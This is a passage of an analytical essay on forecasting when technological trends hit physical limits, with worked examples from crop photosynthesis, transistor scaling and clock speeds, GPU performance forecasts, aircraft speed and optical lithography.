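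Measured efficiency also depends on which outputs are counted. A power station can sell its leftover steam to a factory, and counting that steam as a second product raises the calculated efficiency. Hirsh and Sovacool put the total efficiency of such plants at 50% or more, compared with 40% for the best utility plants that sold only electricity.

### From sunlight to biomass

The ceiling for photosynthesis is the share of the energy in sunlight that remains after a series of losses. *Improving Photosynthetic Efficiency for Greater Yield* (Zhu, Long and Ort, 2010) sets out each loss and gives maxima of 4.6% for C3 plants and 6% for C4 plants. The table follows 100 units of energy in sunlight through these losses.

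| Energy remaining | C3 plants | C4 plants |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching the leaf | 100 | 100 |
| Light at wavelengths that plants can use | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Light that the leaf absorbs | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| After blue and green light lose their extra energy as heat | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Energy available for chemical work | about 23 | about 23 |
| Energy stored in carbohydrate | 12.6 | 8.5 |
| After photorespiration | 6.5 | 8.5 |
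| After respiration | 4.6 | 6.0 |

Plants use light with wavelengths between about 400 and 700 nanometres, which carries just under half of the sun's energy. A blue photon carries up to 75% more energy than a red one, but chlorophyll quickly loses the difference as heat, so every photon contributes only as much energy as a red one. Under the laws of thermodynamics, 63% of a red photon's energy is available for chemical work.

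A C3 plant needs at least eight photons to turn one molecule of carbon dioxide into carbohydrate. Eight moles of red photons supply 874 kilojoules of usable energy, of which the carbohydrate stores 477. C4 plants need at least 12 because they spend extra energy concentrating carbon dioxide around Rubisco, the enzyme that captures it.

Using that extra energy prevents a larger loss. In C3 plants, Rubisco often reacts with oxygen instead of carbon dioxide. Photorespiration, the process that deals with the result, takes about half of the stored energy. In C4 plants, the high concentration of carbon dioxide largely prevents the reaction with oxygen. Finally, all plants burn some carbohydrate to grow and maintain their cells.

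Some of these losses are more fixed than others. A plant cannot avoid the thermodynamic loss, but photorespiration depends on the temperature, the carbon dioxide level and the properties of one enzyme. If breeders could remove it without causing other losses, the C3 maximum would rise from 4.6% to about 8.8%. The figure for the last step, respiration, is an assumption based on observation. Major crops lose between 30% and 60% of the carbon they capture to respiration, and Zhu and colleagues used 30% as the lowest loss that would not harm growth. With a loss of 60%, the C3 maximum would be 2.6%. The published ceiling of 4.6% combines physics with the biology of existing plants, and genetic engineers may be able to change some of that biology.

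Published ceilings can also differ because some are percentages of all sunlight and others are percentages of the light that plants can use. *Synthetic Biology of Plants and Microbes for Agriculture, Environment, and Future Applications* gives a maximum of 12% for plants, twice Zhu and colleagues' 6% for C4 plants. These may be the same estimate, since 6% of all sunlight equals 12.3% of the light that plants can use. A forecaster who compared the 12% figure with a crop's efficiency as a percentage of all sunlight could overestimate the headroom by a factor of two.

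### How close crops come

Under favourable conditions, C3 crops convert about 2% of the energy in sunlight into biomass and C4 crops about 3%, according to *Improving crop yield potential*. This leaves headroom of a factor of 2.3 for C3 crops and 2 for C4 crops, or roughly one doubling each. *Barley's Second Spring as a Model Organism for Chloroplast Research* gives a slightly higher figure of 2.4% for C3 crops in the field. An Illinois soybean crop that Zhu and colleagues analysed converted only about 1.5%, so its headroom was about a factor of three.

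Some plants do much better. Zhu and colleagues report that the grass *Miscanthus × giganteus*, grown at 52° north, converted 7.8% of the usable light it intercepted over a whole season, almost two thirds of the C4 maximum. An Amazonian grass reached the same figure. These results suggest the calculated limit is reasonably tight, at least for C4 plants.

Much of the shortfall in crops comes from too much light. In dim light, a healthy leaf uses more than 80% of the photons it absorbs and often works close to its theoretical maximum. Above about a tenth of full sunlight, it absorbs photons faster than its chemistry can use them. At half of full sunlight it may use as little as 25% of the photons, and in full sunlight less than 10%. A single leaf can therefore be close to its ceiling in the morning and far below it at noon. Breeders could improve the whole crop without changing this chemistry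 by selecting plants whose upper leaves let more light through to the shaded ones below.

### The three factors in crop yield

Farmers harvest grain, so the efficiency of photosynthesis is only one part of yield. Zhu and colleagues write yield potential, the yield of a well-managed crop free of pests, disease and other stress, as a product:

yield = usable sunlight × share intercepted × conversion efficiency × harvest index

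The soybean crop received 620 megajoules of usable light per square metre over the season. It intercepted 89% of this light, converted 3.2% of that into biomass and put 60% of the biomass energy into seeds. The last figure is the harvest index, the share of the plant's energy that ends up in the part farmers harvest. Multiplying the light received by the three percentages gives a seed yield of 10.6 megajoules per square metre, or 4.6 tonnes per hectare.

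The share of light intercepted cannot exceed 100%, so its headroom is at most 1.12. Some light always reaches bare ground before the leaves have grown, so the practical headroom is smaller. The harvest index has a theoretical headroom of 1.67, but a plant needs stems, leaves and roots to produce seeds. Zhu and colleagues see little or no room for improvement in either factor, and they report similar findings for maize, wheat and rice. Conversion efficiency has a headroom of 2.9, since the C3 maximum is 9.4% of usable light.

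Past gains in yield potential came mainly from the two factors that now have little room left to improve. During the Green Revolution, the rapid rise in crop yields that began in the 1960s, breeders shortened the stems of cereals so that more of the plant's energy went into grain. They also developed plants that covered the ground sooner. Photosynthesis contributed little, and it still has the most room to improve largely because breeders have not yet learned how to improve it.

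Farmers could also use more of the year's sunlight. In the American Midwest, *Miscanthus* produced 60% more biomass than maize, with almost the same conversion efficiency, because its leaves covered the ground four weeks earlier and stayed green four weeks longer. Frost and rainfall limit how far the growing season can be extended, and a grain crop may not tolerate the cold as well as *Miscanthus* does.

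### Attempts to raise photosynthesis

An experiment on the Illinois soybeans provides evidence that more photosynthesis can mean more grain, which some plant scientists had doubted because a crop might be unable to use the extra sugar. Researchers raised the carbon dioxide level around open-field plots from 380 to 550 parts per million. Photosynthesis in the leaves rose by 23%, total biomass by 18% and seed yield by 15%, so the gain shrank at each stage but most of it reached the harvest. The yield comparison used one variety in one season, with four plots at each carbon dioxide level, and extra carbon dioxide may affect a crop differently from a genetic change.

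Field trials of genetically altered plants have since produced large but uncertain gains. In 2019 South and colleagues reported that tobacco with a shorter route for photorespiration grew over 40% more biomass. Tobacco is easy to modify, but it is not a grain crop, and more leaf growth does not guarantee more seed. In 2022 De Souza and colleagues reported seed yields up to 33% higher in soybeans modified to adjust faster when their leaves passed from sun into shade. A second season, in which a storm knocked plants over, showed no clear gain. Khaipho-Burch and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2023 that researchers often oversell results from small trials, and that yield claims need testing over several seasons and at many sites. These trials suggest that conversion efficiency can rise, but they do not yet show that farmers can expect steady increases.

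### Yield plateaus

Average rice yields in China rose from 5.4 tonnes per hectare in 1987 to 6.4 in 1997, then showed no clear increase for the next ten years, according to Zhu and colleagues. In 2013 Grassini, Eskridge and Cassman tested historical yields statistically and found plateaus or abrupt slowdowns affecting 31% of the world's production of rice, wheat and maize, including rice in eastern Asia and wheat in north-western Europe.

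A plateau in yields alone does not show which limit a crop has reached. *Improving Potato Stress Tolerance and Tuber Yield Under a Climate Change Scenario* takes the slower growth in major crop yields as a sign that fertiliser, irrigation and better farming methods have brought yields to a theoretical maximum. But growth could also slow because crop prices fall, governments restrict fertiliser or the climate becomes less favourable. Average farm yields can also level off below the potential of the best varieties, because achieving the last few per cent of that potential may cost farmers more than it earns them.

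A forecast can depend heavily on the choice of ceiling, as it does for Chinese rice. From 1987 to 1997, yields grew at a rate that would double them in 41 years. If rice had the same headroom in conversion efficiency as the Illinois soybeans, a forecaster in 1997 would have calculated that yields could double another 1.6 times, which would sustain the trend until about 2060 at the latest. But past growth in yield potential had come mainly from light interception and the harvest index. If the harvest index could rise no further and rice already intercepted 89% of the light, perfect interception would have sustained the trend only until about 2004. The later date assumed that breeders would learn to raise conversion efficiency in time to replace these earlier sources of growth.

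## Stalls before or near a named limit: transistors and aircraft speed

Computer chips and aircraft each have one famous limit, the size of an atom for chips and the speed of sound for aircraft. This makes choosing a ceiling look easier than it does for crops, but the famous limit may not be what stopped progress in either case. Processor clock speeds stopped rising around 2005, when a transistor's gate was still more than a hundred atoms long. Airliners settled at about 85% of the speed of sound, although other aircraft had been exceeding it since 1947.

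### Dennard scaling

A transistor is a switch. The voltage on its gate determines whether current flows through the channel underneath. A clock sets how many steps a processor takes per second, so faster switches allow a faster clock.

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, showed how to shrink a transistor without changing how it works. An engineer divides every length and every voltage by the same factor, κ, and multiplies the concentration of impurities in the silicon by κ. The electric fields inside the transistor then stay the same, with these results:

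1. Each transistor takes up 1/κ² of its former area, so κ² times as many fit on a chip.
2. Each one switches κ times faster.
3. The energy per switch, which is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, falls by a factor of κ³.
4. Each transistor therefore uses 1/κ² of its former power, and the power per unit of chip area does not change.

With the usual κ of 1.4, each generation of chips had twice as many transistors, ran 40% faster and produced no more heat. To test the theory, Dennard and colleagues built two sets of transistors whose insulating layers differed fivefold in thickness. After they rescaled the voltages and currents by five, the measurements closely matched.

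Chip designers then raised clock speeds faster than these rules allowed. Clock frequency doubled in each generation, and the heat produced per unit of area rose about 30-fold, according to *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues. The extra speed came from doing less work in each clock cycle. The number of times a simple circuit could switch during one cycle fell from 60–90 in the late 1980s to 12–25 in 2003–2004, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011).

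### Why voltage stopped falling

The 1974 paper also identified a property that does not scale. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, because some electrons have enough thermal energy to cross the barrier that should stop them. The number that cross falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) each time the barrier rises by kT/q, where k is the Boltzmann constant, T the temperature in kelvin and q the charge of an electron. At room temperature kT/q is 26 millivolts, so a tenfold drop in current requires raising the barrier by 26 × ln 10, or about 60 millivolts. The formula contains no lengths, so making the transistor smaller does not reduce this voltage.

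Real transistors need a larger change, which the National Research Council puts at about 100 millivolts. One reason is that the gate controls the barrier imperfectly, which multiplies the ideal value by about 1.3. Another is that chips run hot, and at 100 °C the ideal value is 74 millivolts. Multiplying that by 1.3 gives 96 millivolts.

A transistor turns on at its threshold voltage, which used to be around 800 millivolts. Lowering it to 200 millivolts multiplies the current that leaks through when the transistor is off by about a million. Chipmakers could ignore this increase for decades because the leakage was so small at first. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) reports that leakage became a significant part of total power in the "90-nanometre" generation, whose gates were about 50–70 nanometres long.

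At that point, a lower threshold voltage no longer saved energy. Lowering the supply voltage alone would have made the transistors slower, and lowering both would have let too much current leak. Horowitz and colleagues explain that total power is lowest when leakage power is about 30% of switching power. From the mid-1990s, the supply voltage had fallen in proportion to the size of a chip's features, at about 10 volts per micrometre. On that trend, a 45-nanometre process would have run at 0.45 volts, but the voltage stayed near 1 volt.

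Under Dennard's rules, power per unit of area doubles with each generation if voltage stays fixed while transistors shrink and speed up. Processors were already close to 130 watts, which the National Research Council describes as the physical limit for air cooling. Markov recounts that Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because it would have needed awkward cooling. The industry's roadmap had expected 10 gigahertz by the 45-nanometre generation, but chips of that generation ran at 3–4 gigahertz.

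Besides heat, clock speeds stalled because designers had already used up most of the gains from doing less work per cycle, and further cuts raised power use without adding much performance. According to the National Research Council, if Intel's i486 and its later Pentium 4 were made with the same manufacturing technology, the Pentium 4 would be about six times as fast but use 23 times as much power. Manufacturers therefore switched to putting several simpler processors, or cores, on one chip.

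### The distance to an atom in 2005

A forecaster who had used the atomic limit to predict clock speed would have been far too optimistic. Shrinking a 50-nanometre gate to 0.7 nanometres, the boundary in Epoch AI's GPU forecast, takes 6.2 halvings. Nominal process size halved every 4.8 years in Epoch AI's data, so shrinking could have continued until about 2034, but clock speeds stopped rising almost at once.

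One part of the transistor had nearly reached atomic size, however. The insulating layer under the gate leaked heavily once it was less than about seven atoms thick, according to Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026). Electrons can pass through such a thin layer by quantum tunnelling, even without the energy to climb over the barrier. In 2007 manufacturers began using hafnium oxide, which gives the gate the same control with a thicker layer. This let them avoid the atomic limit on the insulator within a few years, but not the thermal limit on voltage.

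Engineers had known about both problems for a long time. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a forum review, describes a 1995 paper in which Davari, Dennard and Shahidi explained them and expected them to cause little trouble until 2004. That date was about right, though it was also the last year the paper covered. In 2001 the industry's roadmap warned that a "Red Brick Wall" of unsolved problems might stop further shrinking as early as 2003, but shrinking continued. The review concludes that the limits were easy to foresee, but nobody could be sure which ones engineers would get around.

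The thermal limit applies only to transistors in which electrons climb over a barrier, and it varies with temperature. *2D Canonical Approach for Beating the Boltzmann Tyranny Using Memory* (2025) cites laboratory devices that need as little as 2.3 millivolts for a tenfold change in current. *Sub-Thermionic Switching in a Negative-Capacitance Bandgap-Change Field-Effect Transistor* (2026) describes a design that needs 25 millivolts at room temperature, but its current is only 121 times higher when on than when off, compared with many thousands of times in ordinary logic transistors. Cooling to 100 K lowers the limit to about 20 millivolts, but the National Research Council found that refrigeration usually costs more than it saves.

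### Names and dimensions

Chip density kept improving after clock speeds stalled, but the names of manufacturing processes make the remaining distance to an atom look much smaller than it is. A "3-nanometre" chip has no important part that measures 3 nanometres. Until the mid-1990s, the name roughly matched both the length of the gate and half the distance between neighbouring wires. These measures then diverged, and the "130-nanometre" process had 70-nanometre gates, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Better Way to Measure Progress in Semiconductors*. Later, companies named each new process by multiplying the number in the previous name by 0.7. Industry roadmap writers quoted in EDACafe (2020) called the result "a complete detachment" between names and features.

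Two real dimensions, gate length and gate pitch, are more informative. Gate length is the distance the current travels under the gate. Gate pitch is the distance from one gate to the next, which also has to fit an electrical contact and insulation on both sides. SemiWiki's *Standard Cell Scaling* puts the shortest practical gate at about 30 nanometres for flat transistors, 16 for FinFETs (whose channel stands up like a fin) and 13 for nanosheets (in which the gate surrounds thin horizontal channels).

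The newest roadmap comes from imec, a Belgian research centre that works with the main chipmakers. The table uses figures from Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. A logic cell is a standard building block of a chip. Multiplying its height by the gate pitch gives a rough measure of the area each piece of logic needs.

| Process name | Expected | Gate pitch | Cell height | Area compared with N2 |
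|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 ("2 nm") | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 100% |
| A14 ("1.4 nm") | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 82% |
| A10 ("1 nm") | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 65% |
| A7 ("0.7 nm") | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 53% |
| A5 ("0.5 nm") | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 42% |
| A3 ("0.3 nm") | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 31% |

These are typical values for each generation, and products vary. TSMC's "3-nanometre" process already has a pitch of 45 nanometres, tighter than the roadmap's figure for "2-nanometre" chips. By 2041 the roadmap reaches a process called A2, or "0.2 nanometres", according to Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026). That would be smaller than a silicon atom if it were a real length.

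On this roadmap, density rises 3.2-fold in twelve years, or one doubling every seven years. Only about a fifth of the improvement, measured in doublings, comes from placing gates closer together. Most of it comes from shorter cells, and from 2033 chipmakers are expected to achieve this partly by stacking the two types of transistor in a logic circuit one on top of the other.

Gates stop getting closer because the gate has less control over the current in shorter transistors and a tighter pitch leaves no room for the contacts, not directly because of atomic size. Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* reports an industry white paper's forecast that gate length would level off near 12 nanometres. That is more than 20 times the spacing of silicon's crystal lattice and would leave four halvings before 0.7 nanometres. Lammers reports in Semiconductor Digest that Intel researchers have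 made working transistors with 6-nanometre gates, but a chipmaker also has to make billions of them reliably and connect them.

The expected end date has also moved later. The white paper predicted that traditional shrinking would end around 2024. The IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020) put the end around 2028, and imec now expects gate pitch to stop shrinking around 2030. The forecasters were right that shrinking was becoming harder, but they underestimated how long engineers could continue.

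### Clock speed, density and cost

Progress in clock speed, density and cost per transistor slowed at different times. Clock speed stalled around 2005. Density growth had slowed by 2015, but density is still rising. The IEEE roadmap projected that clock speeds would rise from 3.1 gigahertz in 2020 to 3.5 in 2025, then fall to 2.9 in 2034 as thinner wires increase resistance. If power per unit of area had to stay constant, the average clock speed in 2034 would be 0.8 gigahertz.

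Denser chips therefore no longer bring faster clocks. In imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs*, the aim for stacked transistors is to keep a test circuit's speed constant between generations while limiting the rise in power density, and even that requires several design changes.

The evidence on cost is weaker because manufacturers rarely publish their costs. New Electronics' *A question of scale* reports that Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, projected that wafers, the discs of silicon from which chips are cut, would cost 13% more with each generation while the cost per transistor fell by 32%. This requires density to rise by about 66% each time. TSMC's N2 process is only 1.15 times as dense as its predecessor, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC shares deep-dive details about its cutting edge 2nm process node* (2024). If wafers cost 13% more and hold 15% more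 transistors, the cost per transistor falls by less than 2%.

These differences affect which ceiling a forecaster should choose. Atomic size limits transistor density, although chipmakers meet several other obstacles before reaching that limit. Atomic size has little to do with the price of a wafer, and clock speed reached a limit set by heat.

### Epoch AI's forecast for GPUs

Epoch AI's 2022 forecast is the clearest attempt to estimate when transistors will reach the atomic limit. It extended past trends in GPUs until transistors reached atomic size. Its measure of performance is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a chip can perform per second on 32-bit numbers.

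In the study's fitted equation, performance rises with the number of cores to the power 0.92 and falls with process size to the power 0.40. Doubling the cores raises performance by 89%. Halving the process size raises performance by only 32% if the number of cores stays the same, but a smaller process size also makes room for more cores.

In the forecast, transistors stop shrinking first, with a median date of 2030. Designers can then still add cores by using fewer transistors for each one, until a core becomes too small to work well. No GPU in the data had fewer than about 600,000 transistors per core. The median date for this second limit is 2033, after which performance is flat. Epoch AI expects this plateau to come between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

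Epoch AI took most of its size limits from the physics literature, where they range from about 0.7 to 3 nanometres. If size halves every 4.8 years, shrinking from 3 to 0.7 nanometres takes ten years, so the choice of limit matters. The published limits also apply to different parts of a transistor. The 3-nanometre figure is for gate length, whereas 0.7 nanometres is the width of the fin in a 2020 prototype.

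A larger problem is that the trend line uses process names. Epoch AI acknowledged that process size "seems to be a made-up term" but found that it had closely followed the smallest real dimension of transistors in the past. There were few data on FinFETs, though, and the new roadmap casts doubt on whether the relationship will last. In the roadmap, the gate pitch is still 42 nanometres in 2033, when the process name reaches 0.7 nanometres. The pitch levels off around 2030, the same year as Epoch AI's median for the end of shrinking, but at dozens of times the size of an atom, so the date could be right for a different reason.

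The method also gives inconsistent ceilings. For typical GPUs, it predicts a plateau at 3 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is higher than the plateau it predicts for the best GPUs. Epoch AI attributes this to faster past growth among typical GPUs and trusts the forecast for the best ones more.

Chips on sale in 2026 have reached the lower end of the predicted range. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for games, has a peak of about 1.05 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, and AMD's MI355X, a chip for AI, reaches about 1.6 × 10¹⁴. The upper end of the range is 6.4 times the MI355X's peak, or 2.7 doublings away. At the study's doubling time of 2.7 years for the best GPUs, chips would reach it in about 2032, seven years after the MI355X's launch, so the forecast has not yet been properly tested.

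For AI, however, 32-bit arithmetic has become the wrong measure. Modern AI chips devote much of their area to units that multiply grids of numbers, often stored in 16, 8 or 4 bits. The MI355X performs about 10¹⁶ operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic, 64 times its 32-bit rate and ten times the top of Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI explicitly excluded these specialised units. The 4-bit and 32-bit rates are not equivalent, because 4-bit numbers are much less precise, but many AI models can run with them.

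Designers' choices can also slow the growth of 32-bit performance when no physical limit is near. Nvidia's B200 has 2.6 times as many transistors as the earlier H100, but its 32-bit rate is only about 20% higher. Nvidia used most of the additional transistors for other things, including low-precision arithmetic. A forecaster who looked only at the 32-bit figures might mistake this for the predicted plateau.

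Epoch AI also left out stacking. The MI355X GPU stacks eight computing chips on two others that handle communication, so one product can contain more silicon than a single chip allows. Stacking does not make transistors smaller, and it makes heat harder to remove, but because of it the size of an atom does not by itself determine a GPU's performance.

### Propellers and the presumptive anomaly

Propeller aircraft had a speed limit that engineers could calculate long before aircraft reached it. The tip of a propeller moves forward with the aircraft while also moving in a circle, so its total speed is:

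tip speed = √(aircraft speed² + rotation speed²)

The tips of a propeller 3.4 metres across that turns 1,300 times a minute circle at 833 km/h. They also move forward with the aircraft, so at cruising altitude, where sound travels at about 1,060 km/h, they reach the speed of sound when the aircraft is flying at only 656 km/h. Shock waves then form on the blades, drag rises sharply and the propeller turns less of the engine's power into thrust.

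The power required also rises steeply with speed. Drag grows roughly with the square of speed, and power is drag times speed, so flying twice as fast takes about eight times the power, even before shock waves add drag. A piston engine with that much power would be very heavy.

The historian Edward Constant, in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), used this case to define a "presumptive anomaly". It occurs when a technology still works well, but science indicates that it will fail under future conditions or that a very different technology will do much better. In the 1920s, aerodynamic theory implied that well-streamlined aircraft could fly far faster than existing ones, and that propellers would become inefficient at those speeds.

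Frank Whittle, then a cadet in Britain's Royal Air Force, argued in a 1928 thesis that aircraft could fly at about 800 km/h in the thin air at high altitude. That was roughly three times as fast as the fighters of the day. In January 1930 he applied for a patent on a jet engine, which has no propeller. Propeller aircraft kept getting faster through the 1930s, and in April 1939 a German one set a speed record of 755 km/h. The first turbojet aircraft flew four months later.

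Whittle could not have gotten this warning from slowing growth, because the stall had not begun. Knowing the limit was useful mainly because he could tell from it which component to replace. It did not determine what would happen next, since most engine makers could use the same aerodynamic theory and still kept improving piston engines.

Engineers could exceed the propeller limit, the speed at which propellers become inefficient, if they had enough power and accepted the noise. In 1960 the Tu-114, a Soviet airliner with large, slow-turning propellers, set a speed record of 877 km/h. Its blade tips moved faster than sound, and the aircraft was extremely noisy.

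### The sound barrier

Drag on an aircraft rises as it nears the speed of sound, or Mach 1. Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so some of it becomes supersonic while the aircraft is still slower than sound. Shock waves form where this air slows down again. They add drag by using up energy, and can add more by making the airflow break away from the wing. In the 1930s, wind-tunnel measurements showed drag rising so steeply that newspapers began writing about a "sound barrier".

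No physical law prevented an object from exceeding the speed of sound. Rifle bullets did so routinely, and Germany's V-2 rocket had done so in 1942. Engineers did not yet know whether an aircraft could have enough thrust or whether its pilot could keep control, since shock waves made ordinary tail surfaces less effective. On 14 October 1947, Chuck Yeager flew the rocket-powered Bell X-1 at Mach 1.06. The X-1 was shaped like a bullet, and its pilot could tilt the entire horizontal tail. Within about a decade, air forces had fighters in service that flew at twice the speed of sound.

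A forecast that aircraft would not exceed Mach 1 would therefore have been badly wrong for aircraft in general but very accurate for airliners.

### Why airliners stayed near Mach 0.85

A jet can fly faster with relatively little extra fuel until it reaches the speed at which drag rises sharply. Designers have moved that speed closer to Mach 1 by sweeping wings backwards. In a simplified picture, shock waves depend on the part of the airflow that crosses the wing at a right angle to its front edge. With a sweep of 35°, a wing at Mach 0.85 behaves roughly as a straight wing would at Mach 0.70. Long-distance airliners cruise close to the speed at which drag rises sharply, so flying a little faster would use much more fuel.

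Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner that carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, flew at Mach 2, twice the speed of sound. At that speed its wings produced only about 7 units of lift for each unit of drag, compared with about 17 for a Boeing 747 at its own cruising speed, so Concorde needed more than twice the thrust to carry the same weight. It had about 100 seats and could carry about 95 tonnes of fuel, most of which it needed to cross the Atlantic.

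Noise reduced Concorde's market further. A supersonic aircraft drags a shock wave along the ground, which people hear as a sonic boom. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land, so Concorde could not use its speed on American domestic routes. Oil prices also rose sharply that year. Only British Airways and Air France operated Concorde, with 14 aircraft between them.

Airlines have also rejected much smaller increases in speed. In 2001 Boeing proposed the Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown just below Mach 1. Airlines preferred lower fuel costs, and at the end of 2002 Boeing dropped the project in favour of the aircraft that became the 787. The 787 cruises at Mach 0.85, and Boeing promised it would use about 20% less fuel than the aircraft it replaced. The industry still had better engines and materials, but it used them to save fuel.

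No airline has flown passengers at supersonic speed since Concorde retired. The American company Boom Supersonic broke the sound barrier in January 2025 with a small test aircraft, the XB-1, and is developing an airliner for 60 to 80 passengers that would cruise at Mach 1.7. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land and set noise standards instead. NASA's X-59, which is shaped to turn the sonic boom into a quieter thump, made its first flight that October.

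Aircraft can also fly slightly faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the surface than in the cold air above, which bends the shock wave back upwards. This works only up to about Mach 1.3, depending on the weather. Quieter designs and new rules could open more routes to supersonic airliners, but they would still need much more fuel per passenger than subsonic ones.

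### Laws that forbid and laws that make progress expensive

The drag rise near Mach 1 makes speed more expensive, but it is not an absolute limit like the Carnot bound on an engine's efficiency between two given temperatures, which no amount of money can overcome. An air force may pay for the extra speed when an airline will not, so the same drag rise can stall the trend in airliner speed without stalling the trend in military aircraft speed.

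The limit on clock speed is also a practical one, although it stems from a physical law. A conventional transistor at room temperature needs at least 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold. This makes each increase in clock speed generate more heat, but it does not set a maximum speed. In 2024 Intel sold a desktop processor that could reach 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts, and enthusiasts have pushed similar chips past 9 gigahertz by cooling them with liquid helium. For ordinary buyers, clock speeds have risen since 2005, but by a factor of less than two.

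When a physical law forbids further progress, a forecaster can use the headroom and the doubling time to calculate the latest date the trend could end. If the law only makes progress more expensive, there is no such date, and the forecaster needs to know how fast costs rise and how much buyers will pay. One way to tell these cases apart is to look for something that has already passed the supposed limit. Bullets flew faster than sound before 1947, so the remaining problems for aircraft had to be engineering and cost.

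Limits set by cost can move a long way when demand changes. In 2011 the National Research Council treated 130 watts as the most heat that air cooling could remove from a processor. AMD's MI355X uses up to 1,400 watts, spread over several pieces of silicon and cooled by liquid. AI companies will pay for the pumps and pipes that liquid cooling requires, whereas Intel's processors in 2004 had to work in ordinary desktop computers.

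## Calculated limits that were passed: lithography, disk drives and algorithms

Around 1980, chipmaking specialists used a formula from optics to calculate that light could not print lines finer than about 1.4 micrometres. Chipmakers now use light to print lines more than a hundred times finer. The formula still holds, but the specialists put the wrong values into it.

Makers of disk drives and solar panels have also passed limits that experts had calculated. In October 2026, two computer scientists published algorithms that beat a limit their field had relied on for years. The weight a forecaster should give a calculated limit depends on why these limits failed.

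### The 1.4-micrometre limit

A photolithographic aligner shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with resist, a chemical that reacts to light. Washing away the exposed resist leaves a pattern that guides the next step of manufacturing. The finest line an aligner can print depends on its resolution, for which smaller is better:

resolution = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

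The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k₁ covers most other influences, including the quality of the resist and how precisely the factory controls the process.

Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, traced the history of this limit through trade journals and interviews with more than a hundred people in the industry. The experts reasoned as follows:

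1. In production, k₁ was about 1.
2. The numerical aperture could not go much above 0.167.
3. Aligners used light with a wavelength of 436 nanometres, which gave a resolution of 436/0.167 nanometres, or 2.6 micrometres.
4. Wavelengths below about 240 nanometres seemed impractical, so the best possible resolution was 240/0.167 nanometres, or 1.44 micrometres.

By this calculation the headroom was only 1.8, so features could not halve in size again before reaching the limit. Aligners in the late 1960s had printed features of 10–15 micrometres, and if features kept shrinking at the same pace as since then, they would reach the limit in about four years. X-rays and electron beams have much shorter wavelengths than light, and the experts expected one of them to replace it before the end of the 1980s.

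The experts had two reasons for the figure of 0.167. First, the aligners that dominated the market from 1974 to 1980 focused light with mirrors, and mirror systems with larger apertures are very difficult to build. Second, a larger aperture makes the image blur sooner above and below the plane of focus. The depth of focus is 0.5 × wavelength / aperture², so doubling the aperture makes the finest line half as wide but cuts the depth of focus to a quarter. Chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution, to leave a margin for error. With k₁ at 1, the ratio of depth of focus to resolution is 0.5 divided by the aperture, which equals three when the aperture is 0.167.

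### How chipmakers passed it

Both reasons failed within about ten years. In 1978 manufacturers introduced aligners with refractive lenses, which bend light through glass and can have larger apertures. Nikon and Canon, two Japanese companies with long experience in optics, entered the industry in the early 1980s and made a series of advances in lens design, which experts had considered a mature science. Western rivals took years to match them.

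The larger lenses were useful only because chipmakers also learned to work with a shallower depth of focus. By the early 1990s, leading factories needed a depth of focus only about equal to the resolution, which allowed an aperture of 0.5. With 240-nanometre light, this aperture reduces the depth of focus from 4.3 micrometres to 0.48, so a factory has to control the height of the wafer's surface about nine times more precisely. Better resists and production control also lowered k₁ to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in research laboratories.

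The table shows how these changes affect the limit. The last column uses the most extreme values that optics allows in air for evenly spaced lines printed in one exposure.

| | Assumed around 1980 | Best values by 1994 | Extreme values in air |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Numerical aperture | 0.167 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Wavelength | 240 nm | 240 nm | 240 nm |
| Resolution | 1.44 µm | 0.24 µm | 0.06 µm |

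Tripling the aperture and halving k₁ made the limit six times finer with no change in wavelength, the only input the experts had expected to improve. The figure in the last column is also much closer to a true physical limit than the experts' figure was. A forecaster using that figure around 1980 would have counted more than five halvings remaining instead of less than one.

In 1994, experts put the limit at about 200 nanometres and expected chipmakers to replace light in their most advanced production within three or four years. Instead, chipmakers moved to light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and, from the mid-2000s, filled the gap between the lens and the wafer with water. A numerical aperture above 1 is impossible in air, but these immersion lenses reach 1.35 and print lines about 38 nanometres wide. Chipmakers also got around the minimum value of k₁ by splitting a dense pattern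 between two or more exposures. So even the extreme values in the table depended on the design.

Since about 2019, leading factories have also used extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The newest machines print lines about 8 nanometres wide. Researchers originally called extreme ultraviolet light "soft X-rays", so in a sense the old forecast came true about 30 years late.

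Cost was the main reason optical lithography outlasted its rivals for so long. According to *Limits of Lithography* (2001), a Bell Labs paper, it had nearly always been cheaper to keep improving optical machines than to replace them. X-ray machines also had to meet a rising standard. The first ones aimed at features of 1–1.5 micrometres, but by 1994 they needed to reach about 0.1 micrometres to replace optical machines. IBM alone had invested more than a billion dollars in X-ray lithography.

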